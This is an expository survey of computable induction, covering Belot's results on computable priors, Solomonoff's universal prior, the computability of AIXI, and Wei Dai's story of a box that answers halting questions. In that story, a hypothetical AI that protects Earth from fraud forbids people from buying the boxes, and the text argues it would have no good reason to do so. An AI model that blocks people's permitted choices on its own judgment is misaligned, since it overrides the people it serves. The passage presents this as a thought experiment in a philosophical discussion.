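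But a partial predictor can reduce its error rate to zero on every computable stream, as Karlis Podnieks proved in 1975. After n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one of them reproduces all n bits and outputs the next, which it uses as its prediction. Each program can cause at most one mistake, because after a mistake it no longer fits the data. The predictor therefore makes at most about twenty wrong predictions in the first million bits. It may fail to answer early on, before log₂ n reaches the number of a program that generates the stream.

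### What a confident Bayesian can learn

Belot says that a prior confidently learns a stream if the probability it assigns to the correct next bit tends to 1. Computable priors can confidently learn exactly the classes of streams that total predictors can learn.

If a class is listable, we again add the streams that end in endless zeros, and give the k-th stream on the resulting list probability 9/10ᵏ. This prior is computable, and an agent that uses it confidently learns every stream on the list because each has positive probability.

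Conversely, any computable prior gives a total predictor. The predictor approximates to within 0.1 the prior's probability that the next bit is a one, then guesses a one if the approximation is above 1/2 and a zero otherwise. It always answers, and it is right whenever the prior gives the correct bit a probability above 0.6. It therefore learns every stream that the prior confidently learns.

For every computable prior, there is a self-describing stream on which the prior's probability for the correct next bit doesn't tend to 1. A short program predicts the same stream with one mistake. This is a real disadvantage of conditioning if we expect a successful Bayesian to become confident.

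Letting the prior fail at some positions doesn't help much. In the earlier game, two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a stream. A class of computable streams is effectively meagre if the second player can follow a program that always keeps the stream out of the class. Belot proves that a class is effectively meagre if a total predictor's error rate stays below one half in the limit on every stream in it. On each turn, the second player adds the opposite of what the predictor guesses until fewer than a third of its guesses have been right. A class is also effectively meagre if a computable prior learns every stream in it confidently except at a set of positions that makes up less than half of the stream. The class of self-describing streams is not effectively meagre, so no computable prior can learn all of them in even this weaker sense.

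### Priors that stay near one half

Conditioning involves no such loss if we ask only that the agent favour the correct bit. In Belot's terms, a prior diffidently learns a stream if it gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2 all but finitely many times. For every predictor, total or partial, some computable prior always favours the bit the predictor guesses.

To construct this prior, we start with a probability of 1/2 for each possible next bit and run the predictor on the record so far. If it outputs a bit after one step, we raise that bit's probability to 0.51. If it takes two steps, we raise the probability to 0.501, for three steps to 0.5001, and so on. If it never outputs a bit, both probabilities stay at 1/2. A program can compute these probabilities to any accuracy, because a late output hardly changes them. Multiplying the probabilities of successive bits gives every record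 a positive prior probability, so the agent can condition on its data in the usual way.

The prior can imitate a partial predictor because a program can't always determine whether a computable number is exactly 1/2, or exactly zero. If the predictor never outputs a bit, the prior assigns probability 1/2 to each bit, but the agent can never establish that the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose the agent uses the predictor for self-describing streams and takes 1,000 steps to find the next bit. It then gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰¹. Being right a billion times in a row doesn't make it more confident. If it had to bet at even odds, it would win every bet after its one mistake, but it would never pay more than 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar.

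Belot proves that no other construction can avoid this problem. If a computable prior diffidently learns a class that is not listable, then for any given margin, its probabilities come within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often on some stream in the class. Suppose instead that on each stream in the class, only finitely many of the probabilities were within 0.01 of 1/2. A program could then approximate the probabilities to within 0.005 and guess the bit that seems more likely. This program would be a total predictor that learns the whole class, so the class would be listable. The same argument works for any other margin.

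Belot's own proof uses a threshold that the prior's probabilities never equal. Belot (2024) shows in *Unprincipled* that every interval of probabilities contains a computable threshold of this kind. If a coin's chance of producing a zero equals the threshold, the agent will never assign that probability to a zero on the next toss, whatever finite record of tosses it has seen. Many philosophers think that a rational agent's credences should defer to the chances. Belot argues in *That Does Not Compute* that no computable agent can meet this requirement on a surprising number of theories that reduce chances to patterns of events.

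### Leaving out what the agent knows

A prior that stays near one half, never giving the next bit a probability above 0.51, gives every individual stream probability zero. There are only countably many computable streams, so the probability that the stream is computable is also zero. The agent is therefore certain that no program generates its data, even when a program does and the agent keeps favouring the correct next bit.

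Belot proves that no computable prior can both learn every self-describing stream, even diffidently, and give probability 1 to the set of computable streams. If a prior did both, then after any record, some computable stream continuing it would have positive probability, and along that stream the prior's probability for the correct next bit would tend to 1. A program could therefore start from any record and find an extension after which the prior gives some bit a probability above 0.9.

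For each k, a program can write k zeros and a one, then search for an extension after which the prior assigns low probability to one of the two possible next bits. It appends the extension and that unlikely bit, then repeats the search forever. By the recursion theorem, there is some k for which program k generates the resulting stream, so the stream is self-describing. But the prior assigns low probability to the correct next bit infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every self-describing stream.

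This proof assumes only that, after every record, the prior still gives the stream some positive probability of being computable. So any agent that has a computable prior and learns all the self-describing streams must become certain, after some record, that its stream is not computable. The agent can start out believing the opposite. For example, its prior can give probability 0.99 to the all-zeros stream and the remaining 0.01 to the near-half prior for self-describing streams. The agent then starts out 99% sure that its stream is computable, and it still learns every self-describing stream, but as soon as it sees a one, it becomes certain that the stream is not computable.

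Suppose someone truthfully tells this agent at the start that its stream is computable. The agent gives this information probability 0.99, so it can condition on it, and it becomes certain that every bit is a zero. If a one then appears, the agent has observed an event to which it gave probability zero, and the ratio formula no longer determines what it should believe. An agent that uses only the near-half prior gives the information probability zero, so it can't condition on it.

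The usual Bayesian advice to include all relevant background knowledge in the prior can conflict with a computable agent's aim of predicting well. If the agent knows that its stream is computable and builds that knowledge into a computable prior, there will be self-describing streams that it can't learn.

One response is to treat the prior as a tool for prediction rather than a full description of what the agent believes. A bookmaker would find it hard to exploit the difference between the prior and the agent's beliefs, because no finite amount of data from the stream can settle a bet on whether the stream is computable.

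The agent can also give up countable additivity, as Adam Elga suggests in reply to Belot's objection about overconfidence. It can then keep the near-half prior's probabilities for finite records and still be certain that its stream is computable, because every finite record has a computable continuation. But it makes exactly the same predictions as an agent that is certain the stream is not computable, so knowing that the stream is computable does not improve its predictions.

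### Do the examples depend on coding tricks?

Each self-describing stream contains the number of a program that generates it, and the successful predictor only has to read that number. Which streams are self-describing depends on how we number the programs, so one could dismiss these examples much as Carnap dismissed the law about prime-numbered positions.

Belot's results suggest that only part of the problem comes from the coding. In the tables below, a class is large if it is not effectively meagre. The first table covers predictors.

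| Type of predictor | Finitely many failures | Error rate tends to zero | Error rate below one half in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program | Some large class, but not all computable streams | All computable streams | All computable streams |
| Learner by enumeration | No large class | Not all computable streams; large classes open | Not all computable streams; large classes open |
| Total program | No large class | No large class | No large class |

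The second table covers computable priors. A prior is discrete if it gives probability 1 to some countable set of streams. Any prior that gives probability 1 to the stream being computable is discrete.

| Type of prior | Confident learning | Diffident learning | Favours the correct bit except in a vanishing share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any computable prior | No large class | Some large class, but not all computable streams | All computable streams |
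| Discrete computable prior | No large class | No large class | Open |

Belot thinks it natural to conjecture that the open questions all have negative answers.

Podnieks's predictor brings the error rate to zero on every computable stream, however we number the programs, so it doesn't depend on streams that announce their own programs. A total predictor can't keep its error rate below one half on any large class. Belot takes this to show that the advantage of partial predictors is not always due to coding tricks. The loss of confidence doesn't depend on coding tricks either. The near-half prior that imitates Podnieks's predictor favours the correct bit almost all the time on every computable stream, but no computable prior can be confident on more than half of the bits of every such stream.

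The objection has more force against the result about background knowledge, because that result's proof relies on self-describing streams. Belot leaves open whether a version without them holds, namely that no computable prior that is certain the stream is computable can favour the correct bit almost all the time on every computable stream.

An agent can avoid both losses if it knows a computable limit on how long the program that generates its stream takes to produce each bit. The limit can be very large, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for the n-th bit. We can list all the streams that meet such a limit by stopping each program when its time for a bit runs out and writing a zero if it has not produced the bit. With a suitable computable prior, the agent can then confidently learn every stream on the list and give probability 1 to the true stream being on it. Blum and Blum proved that, for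 a suitable definition of a time limit, every listable class arises in this way.

For any computable time limit, some computable stream takes longer to generate. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017) shows how much uncomputable help a learner needs for a related task, in which it sees random data from an unknown computable measure and must settle on a program for that measure. A learner can succeed on all computable measures if it has access to a function that eventually exceeds every computable function, and any learner that succeeds on all of them can be used to compute such a function.

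## The universal prior and AIXI

One way around Putnam's argument is to let the prior be uncomputable. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define AIXI, an agent that chooses actions to maximize expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper bound for a formal measure of machine intelligence, and says "the big crux" is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

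Like a real agent, AIXI only ever conditions on a finite history. After a thousand steps, this history contains a thousand observations and rewards. Every finite history has positive prior probability, so AIXI can use the ratio formula and never has to condition on a null event. However, no program can compute AIXI's prior or the planning that turns its posterior into an action.

### Defining the prior and the agent

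Solomonoff's universal prior, M, assigns each record x the probability M(x) that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of fair coin tosses. The machine reads its input from left to right and never erases its output. If a 20-bit program makes the machine print x, that program contributes 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, to M(x). A 30-bit program that prints x contributes about a thousandth as much.

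M is also a weighted mixture:

M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

The sum runs over every semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below, and the weights w(ν) are positive and sum to at most 1. A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the probabilities of a record's two continuations may sum to less than the probability of the record itself. A common choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the mixture with these weights agrees with the coin-tossing definition up to a constant factor.

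No program can list exactly the computable measures, which would otherwise be the simpler class to mix. If a program could, their mixture would be a computable prior that learns every computable stream, which Putnam's argument rules out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can tell which programs compute genuine measures, so we can't filter out the rest. A program can list the larger class of semimeasures, and M itself belongs to that class.

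AIXI extends the universal prior to an agent that acts. At each step it takes one of finitely many actions and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which give the probability of each sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions. Its prior is a weighted mixture of all environments that a program can approximate from below. Actions are inputs to the environment, not evidence about it, so AIXI conditions only on the percepts.

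To choose an action, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, the best action it could then take, every percept that might follow that, and so on. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.

### Why M's predictions are only limit-computable

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's contribution to a running total when it prints x. But M(x) is not computable, because M learns every computable stream and no computable prior does. M learns each computable stream because the program that prints the stream contributes the same positive amount to the probability of every initial segment of it.

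M's probability that the next bit is a one is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the record x followed by a one. Suppose the programs found so far give totals of 0.006 for x1 and 0.010 for x, so the ratio is 0.6. If we then find programs with a total weight of 0.002 that print x followed by a zero, the ratio drops to 0.5. If we next find programs with a total weight of 0.003 that print x followed by a one, it rises to 0.6 again. The ratio still converges because both totals converge and M(x) is positive, so M's predictions are limit-computable.

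Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate these predictions from below. Suppose one could. We could then search for a number of ones after which M gives another one a probability above 1/2. The search succeeds because M learns the all-ones stream. We write down that many ones followed by a zero, and repeat the search from there. This produces a computable stream with infinitely many zeros, and M gives each of those zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable stream.

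### How far from computable each version is

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) worked out how closely a program can approximate several versions of the prior and the agent. An agent is ε-optimal if, after every history, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. The recursive value counts each reward when it arrives, while Hutter's original value counts only rewards in histories that never end.

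| Version | How computable it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M of a finite record | From below only | Each program that prints the record adds to the total |
| M's predictions | Limit-computable | They are ratios of two numbers approximated from below |
| Normalized M and its predictions | Limit-computable | Normalizing takes only multiplication and division |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable for some universal machines | It depends on which programs print forever |
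| AIXI with the original value, exact or ε-optimal | Not limit-computable for some universal machines | The value depends on which environments last forever |
| Exact AIXI with the recursive value | Not computable; limit-computable given answers to the halting problem | A program may be unable to recognize a tie |
| ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value | Limit-computable | Ties no longer matter |
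| Exact optimal agent for a computable measure | Limit-computable | Only ties cause difficulty |
| ε-optimal agent for a computable measure | Computable | A finite plan is good enough |

The paper's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable. The paper's theorems show this for the original value on some universal machines. For the recursive value, they show that an optimal agent in one specially built environment is not limit-computable, but they don't show this for AIXI itself.

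The last two rows cover an agent that knows its environment. They also cover an agent with a computable prior over environments, because the average of the environments' predictions is then a computable measure. If its discounting is also computable, such an agent can plan to within any tolerance using a program that always finishes. So if a small tolerance is acceptable, AIXI is uncomputable only because of its prior.

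AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine we use. If it were, a program could simulate it inside an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn that its own policy gets no reward there, so its expected reward would fall toward zero. But this environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w, and that weight never falls below w because the environment has predicted every percept correctly. The expected reward for deviating is therefore at least w. Once the expected reward for AIXI's own policy falls below w, AIXI is choosing an action with less expected reward than an alternative, which contradicts its definition.

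### Ties and infinite horizons

Suppose AIXI can go left or right, and a program approximates the expected reward of each. If the two values differ, the estimates eventually show which is larger. If they are equal, the higher estimate may keep switching between left and right, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate never settles on one. Either action would be fine, but the program cannot determine that the values are equal.

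Leike and Hutter construct a mixture of infinitely many environments, one for each i, in which such ties encode a hard problem. The agent observes a number n and then goes left or right. Going right always leads to a reward of 1 forever. In environment i, going left leads to the same reward if program n halts on input i, and otherwise to no further percepts. The two actions are therefore equally good exactly when program n halts on every input. An agent that goes left in a tie would reveal which programs halt on every input, and no program's guesses about that always converge to the right answer.

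The problem disappears if the program switches actions only when another action's estimate is higher by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.01. The estimates converge, so the program switches only finitely many times, and the action it settles on is worse than the best by at most that tolerance. To keep the total loss over an infinite future below ε, the program can use a smaller tolerance at each later step.

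A tolerance doesn't help with infinite horizons. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) traces this problem to Hutter's original definition of value, which takes the expected reward from histories that last at least m steps and then lets m grow. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.001 and nothing more, but the environment continues forever. The original definition favours the second action. To apply it, an agent has to know which environments go on forever, which is as hard as knowing which programs halt on every input.

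With the recursive value, the agent prefers the reward of 1. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only increase the total, and a program can approximate the total from below. Dividing the total by the probability of the history so far gives a limit-computable value, and the agent can apply the tolerance to that value.

### The missing probability

Suppose that after some record, M assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being a one and 0.3 to it being a zero. The missing 0.2 comes from programs that print the record and then never print anything else. If an agent used these numbers as its credences about the next bit, they would be incoherent, and a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the agent.

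Solomonoff's normalization divides both numbers by their sum, which gives 5/8 and 3/8. This amounts to conditioning at each step on another bit arriving, so the evidence is still finite. The normalized prior is a measure, and it gives every record at least as much probability as M does, so it learns everything M learns. Its probabilities are limit-computable, but a program can no longer approximate them from below.

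Normalizing can change what an agent does. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that seeks percepts with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to learn about its environment. One action produces a percept only one time in ten, but that percept would reveal which of two equally likely environments is real. The other action produces a zero half the time in both environments. Without normalization, the first action scores 0.43 and the second 0.5, so the agent chooses the second and learns nothing. With normalization, the scores are 1 and 0, so it chooses the first.

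We could instead condition once on the event that the stream never ends, which removes every program that prints only finitely many bits. This is an infinitary update, and the result may not be limit-computable. In Leike and Hutter's proof, a special program for each n prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on one input after another, printing a zero each time program n halts. The special program prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input. The proof uses a universal machine on which every other program has a partner of the same length that prints the opposite bits. We can then detect the special program's contribution by comparing the probability of its first n + 2 bits with that of the opposite bits.

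Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that for an agent that maximizes expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state in which every reward is zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent therefore seeks death as the best outcome available. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death along its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk is.

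Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They consider it equally natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance. In the example, the probability of a one could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The agent now has a set of probability measures, and Wyeth and Hutter study what happens if it judges each policy by its worst case over that set.

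These two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces no percept, then or later. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can happen is a reward of 1 at each step from that step on, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. If 0 is also a possible reward, both readings give 2/3.

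An advantage of the worst-case rule is that, for a broad class of utility functions, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is not always possible under the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for obtaining a universal prior, and asks why the possibility that the stream ends shouldn't be encoded in the bits themselves.

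### What M is guaranteed to learn

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from any computable measure μ, M's predictions converge to those of μ with μ-probability one. If μ has weight 2⁻ᴷ in the mixture, the squared differences between the probabilities that M and μ assign to the next bit being a one have an expected total of at most K(ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, we should therefore expect fewer than 3,500 predictions to be off by more than 0.1 over the whole infinite stream. The bound doesn't restrict when these errors occur.

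Another guarantee holds wherever the data come from. Suppose a predictor's score on each bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that bit, so lower totals are better. On every finite record, M's total exceeds any computable predictor's by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's weight. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference is at most 100. This is because a predictor's total is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the whole record, and M gives every record at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the predictor does. If the source is uncomputable, M may still predict badly, but only if every computable predictor does too.

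Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, and these can include random streams. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik proved that for some universal priors, there is a stream that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin but on which the prior's predictions do not converge to 1/2.

We can build an example from Ω, the Martin-Löf random stream on which a fair-coin agent's credence in a confirmable event fails to converge. The example uses an equal mixture of two hypotheses, a fair coin and a semimeasure. The semimeasure gives each record the probability that a fair coin produces a stream that begins with that record and, read as a binary fraction, is less than Ω. A program can approximate this probability from below because the event that the stream is less than Ω is confirmable.

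Now suppose the data are the digits of Ω, and the next digits are a one followed by many zeros. About half the possible continuations are less than Ω, and nearly all of those begin with a zero. The second hypothesis therefore has half as much remaining weight as the coin, and it assigns a probability near 1 to the next bit being a zero. The mixture assigns a probability of about (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3 to a one.

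A random stream contains infinitely many long runs of zeros after a one, so the prediction keeps returning to about 1/3. Adding a small share of any universal prior makes the mixture universal. On a random stream, a universal prior's probabilities are at most a constant times the coin's, so a small enough share hardly changes the predictions.

A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a stream. Hutter and Muchnik also showed that a mixture of only the computable measures converges on every random stream. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there is some stream on which their predictions never converge.

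The guarantee for AIXI is weaker. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not necessarily the results of actions it never tries, so it may never discover that another policy would have earned more. An agent designed by Tor Lattimore explores whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. For suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter's modified version of this agent is limit-computable.

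### Is an uncomputable prior a sensible ideal?

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that Solomonoff's approach essentially solves the problem of induction and can serve as a gold standard for methods we can run. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive the approach from demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent watches a stream and must choose a program whose output will be its prediction.

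Their principle of rationality requires the agent to accept bets consistently. For example, if it accepts two bets separately, it must accept them together. A consistent agent therefore acts as if it assigned probabilities to the possible programs. Indifference requires that its initial choice depend only on the programs' lengths and what is at stake, which leads to the prior M. Time consistency requires that it stick with its choice as long as the data agree with the program's output and the stakes stay the same. The relative probabilities of the streams that the data have not ruled out must then stay the same, so the agent has to condition on the data.

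The derivation gives countably additive probabilities only because Sunehag and Hutter assume that the stakes shrink to zero further down the list of programs. If the stakes are only bounded, the probabilities may be merely finitely additive.

The probabilities that indifference assigns also depend on how we encode the possibilities. In their example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates apples from oranges, the carrot has probability 1/2. If each item has its own symbol, the carrot has probability 1/3. When the possibilities are programs, the choice of universal machine has the same effect. For any two given machines, a single constant bounds the factor by which their priors differ on every record. But Sterkenburg points out that for any one record, we can choose two machines whose priors give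 it probabilities that differ by as large a factor as we like.

The remaining principle, computability, requires that the agent's prediction be the output of a program, but not that a program be able to choose that prediction. No program can follow all four principles. Putnam's argument shows that any program that makes predictions is always wrong on some computable stream, whereas an agent that uses M makes only finitely many mistakes on that stream. The derivation therefore describes what an agent with unlimited computation would do, and leaves open what an agent that is itself a program should do.

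*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends Solomonoff induction as an idealization of learning with unbounded computation. The paper gives the universal machine access to an oracle, a source of answers that the machine could not compute on its own. It proves that a predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction on this machine only to the extent that the predictor has information about the data built in.

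Sterkenburg doubts that such an ideal offers much guidance. A real predictor has to stop approximating M at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and there are computable streams it never learns. If no program can make that decision, a real predictor cannot carry out the method. Sterkenburg also argues that if we accept an uncomputable prior, we might as well use the mixture of all computable measures, which avoids semimeasures.

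The advice to approximate M also excludes very little. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on its resources that make the predictor count as an approximation of M. Sterkenburg grants that we recover M as the limit grows, but the theory doesn't determine which approximations are better in the short term. Two approximations may disagree forever, even on data from a computable source. Sven Neth concludes that defenders of M can't both answer the worry about uncomputability by approximating M and answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that all universal priors converge.

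The bound on M's total score has a computable counterpart. If a program can list a set of computable predictors, such as all those that meet a fixed time limit, an agent can use a computable mixture of them as its prior. On every finite record, the agent's total score exceeds that of each listed predictor by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's weight. The agent can condition on its data with an ordinary program, but the bound does not cover predictors that need more time.

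## Evidence from an uncomputable source

Solomonoff proved that the universal prior M learns to predict data from any computable measure, even when the data stream itself is uncomputable. A fair coin almost certainly produces such a stream, but its measure is among the simplest, and an agent has learned it once its predictions settle near one half. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes the general problem as predicting a black box that emits bits according to an unknown computable distribution.

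A source is uncomputable if no program computes its measure, but some uncomputable sources are still easy to learn. Suppose the binary digits of a coin's chance of landing heads are the halting stream, which records which programs halt. No program can compute this chance, but an agent using Laplace's rule of succession only has to count heads, and its predictions converge to the chance with probability one. Over a million tosses, its total logarithmic score is at most 20 bits worse than that of an agent that knows the chance exactly. Sources are difficult to learn when their outputs follow a definite rule that no program can carry out.

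Solomonoff's theorem guarantees nothing about uncomputable sources. To rely on it everywhere, we would have to assume that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. He cites a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that statisticians can only use what is computable, but nature, as far as Schervish knows, has no such limit. M also has a guarantee that requires no assumption about nature. On every record, its total score stays within a constant of any given computable predictor's. Here the computability restriction applies only to the predictors M is compared with.

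### A box that answers halting questions

Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, a post to a mailing list, tells a story to show that the universal prior leaves something out:

1. Aliens tell us that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell us boxes that answer halting questions, one per hour.
2. They give us a free sample, which we may test but not open.
3. Our scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the claim.
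4. Many people want to buy a box, but an AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids it. The AI uses the universal prior, gives the existence of such a box probability zero, and attributes the correct answers to chance.

Dai concludes that the universal prior doesn't fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, because people would stop rejecting the aliens' claim if they saw enough evidence.

The AI is right about what its prior implies for the oracle hypothesis. If the scientists go through all programs in order, the correct answers form the halting stream. M gives positive probability only to computable streams, and conditioning on finite records can't raise a probability of zero.

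But M includes a better explanation than chance. Of the first 2²⁰ programs, or about a million, some number m eventually halt. A program with m built in can print all the correct answers by running the 2²⁰ programs in parallel until m of them have halted, then printing "halts" for those and "never halts" for the rest. This program needs 21 bits to specify m, about ten to specify the exponent 20, and some constant c for the instructions. M therefore gives the first million correct answers a probability of at least about 2^(−31−c), whereas a fair coin gives them 2^(−1,048,576).

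Each time the agent gives the correct answer a probability below 1/2, the probability of the record at least halves. This can happen at most about 31 + c times in the first million questions. The agent comes to treat the box as a computer with useful information stored inside, and it predicts nearly all the answers, though it never accepts that the box is an oracle. It can do this only because M is uncomputable. The number m is short, but no program can find it for every such list of programs.

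### Belief or prediction?

Defenders of the universal prior reply that an agent can predict the box as well as any computable reasoner can, without believing that the box is an oracle. If human reasoning is computable, the agent can predict the box as well as humans can.

Suppose a woman is 1% confident that the box always answers correctly. Her probability that the next n answers will all be correct is then at least 1%, however large n is. For an agent that uses M, this probability tends to zero as n grows, so the two disagree, but only about the distant future. The woman also can't work out what her belief implies for the next answer, because no program can compute a prior that gives the halting stream positive probability. To bet on the next answer, she has to run the program it concerns for a while or look for a proof, and M's guarantee covers any method of that kind.

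The decision to buy a box doesn't depend on infinitely many answers either. At one question per hour, a box answers about 876,000 questions in a century. If no program that the box labels non-halting has ever halted while people watched, a computable predictor can expect this to continue, and M will do almost as well, so the AI in the story would have no good reason to forbid the sale.

But good predictions don't always lead to good decisions. Let B(m) be the longest running time of any halting program of at most m bits. B eventually exceeds every computable function. Suppose a stream of bits is all ones except for a zero at each position B(2ⁿ). Before each bit, an agent may buy a $1 ticket that pays $2¹⁰⁰ if the bit is zero.

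An agent that uses M buys a ticket whenever its probability for a zero is above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It keeps buying losing tickets at positions with a simple relation to the last zero, such as twice as far along. It eventually stops buying at the actual zeros, because the position of each new zero takes roughly 2ⁿ more bits to specify than the one before, so M gives it a probability far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent's losses grow without limit, while someone who never buys a ticket loses nothing.

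M's guarantee still holds, because every computable predictor also does badly at the zeros. But a person who believed the zeros fall at positions B(2ⁿ) would have reason to refuse the losing tickets, and M can't represent that belief. Prediction is therefore an adequate standard for scoring an agent on a series of answers, but not for every bet it might make.

In a reply titled *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, Ben Goertzel (2005) rejected the distinction that Dai's story depends on. He argued that for a finite mind, "uncomputable" means the same as "uncomputable with my resources", because no evidence it could comprehend would tell them apart. But evidence can favour the oracle hypothesis without proving it, even though any finite set of answers could have come from a large enough computer. An agent with that hypothesis in its prior would grow more confident in it as the box outperformed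 one limited computer after another, much as a run of ones favours the hypothesis that every bit is a one.

### The Omega sheet

In a sharper version of the story, the aliens sell us a sheet of paper that they say shows the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. We check a few digits by working out which short programs halt, and each one matches the sheet. Ω is algorithmically random, so critics claim that an agent with the universal prior gives the next match a probability of 50%, however many digits have matched. People, by contrast, would become more confident with each match.

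The 50% figure is roughly right for an agent that has never seen the sheet. An agent that has seen it can use the very simple rule that the checked digit equals the digit on the sheet. A program can apply this rule without any built-in information about Ω, so M gives the rule positive weight.

Under this rule, 20 matches in a row have probability 1. Under the chance hypothesis, that the checks are independent of the sheet, they have probability 2⁻²⁰, so they favour the rule by about a million to one. If the rule starts out a thousandth as probable as the chance hypothesis, the two are about equally probable after ten matches. After 20, the rule is about a thousand times as probable, and the agent's probability for another match is about 0.9995.

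Ω's randomness helps the agent. A predictor that treats the sheet as coin tosses and then copies it to predict the checks scores 1,000 bits on the sheet and 0 on the checks. M's total score is at most a constant higher. Because Ω is random, M's score on the sheet alone is at least 1,000 bits minus another constant. M's score on the checks is therefore at most the sum of the two constants, even if we check all thousand digits.

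The problem is harder if the sheet is endless. Suppose each digit is followed by its check, so every even bit repeats the odd bit before it. If the odd bits come from an uncomputable source, Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply. Hutter posed this problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) and remarked that every child would quickly see the pattern.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalized version of M also learns it. The probability it assigns to the correct even bit tends to 1, whatever the odd bits are. The same holds for any computable rule that, at every point in the record, either predicts the next bit correctly or explicitly passes. One application is learning to label images, where the labels must follow from the images by a computable rule but the images can come from any source.

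In the proof, we look at the programs that would break the rule at the next bit. Because the rule is computable, we can detect the first violation in a program's output and cut the output off there. Each of these programs then specifies one finite string and where it ends. As the record grows, the weight of the programs that break the rule at the next bit becomes negligible compared with the weight of those that print the record and may continue.

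Without normalization, M can fail on the repeated bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane construct a stream on which most of M's remaining weight repeatedly belongs to programs that will never print another bit. If we write every bit of this stream twice, M's probability for the correct bit at even positions does not converge to 1, although it stays above some positive constant.

Lattimore and colleagues give no rate of convergence for the normalized version. They also suspect that their theorem fails for rules that no program can apply without sometimes running forever. The halting stream has such a rule. A program can predict every 1 in the stream by waiting for the corresponding program to halt, but at a 0 it waits forever when it should make no prediction.

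The rest of the objection concerns digits that nobody can check. Chaitin showed that a sound theory whose theorems a program can list settles only finitely many digits of Ω. Suppose our best theory cannot settle digit 900. The agent still predicts that a check would match the sheet. But M assigns probabilities only to records of data, so it assigns none to "digit 900 of Ω is a one", which is a statement of arithmetic. A person can have a credence in that statement even if its truth makes no difference to any observation.

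### Priors that allow for an oracle

If the sheet is correct, a program can also use it to determine which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt. It runs all programs in parallel until the ones that have halted contribute at least as much to Ω as the number on the sheet. Any program of up to 1,000 bits that is still running will never halt, because it would add at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and make Ω too large to match the sheet. This procedure is computable, though it takes an extremely long time.

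*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) suggests giving an agent extra information either at the start of the data or on an additional input tape of the universal machine. An infinitely long input can't come before the data, because the data would never begin, but it fits on a tape. If the tape holds the halting stream, then "the box gives the answers on the tape" is a short program, and the agent can learn that the box is an oracle.

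Someone has to supply the tape, and no finite test can show that all of it is correct. The usual proof that no program solves the halting problem also still works when every program can read the tape, so none of them can decide which tape-reading programs halt. If the aliens sold a box that could, the agent would assign probability zero to the hypothesis that the box works. Dai makes the same objection to any prior based on a more powerful type of computer.

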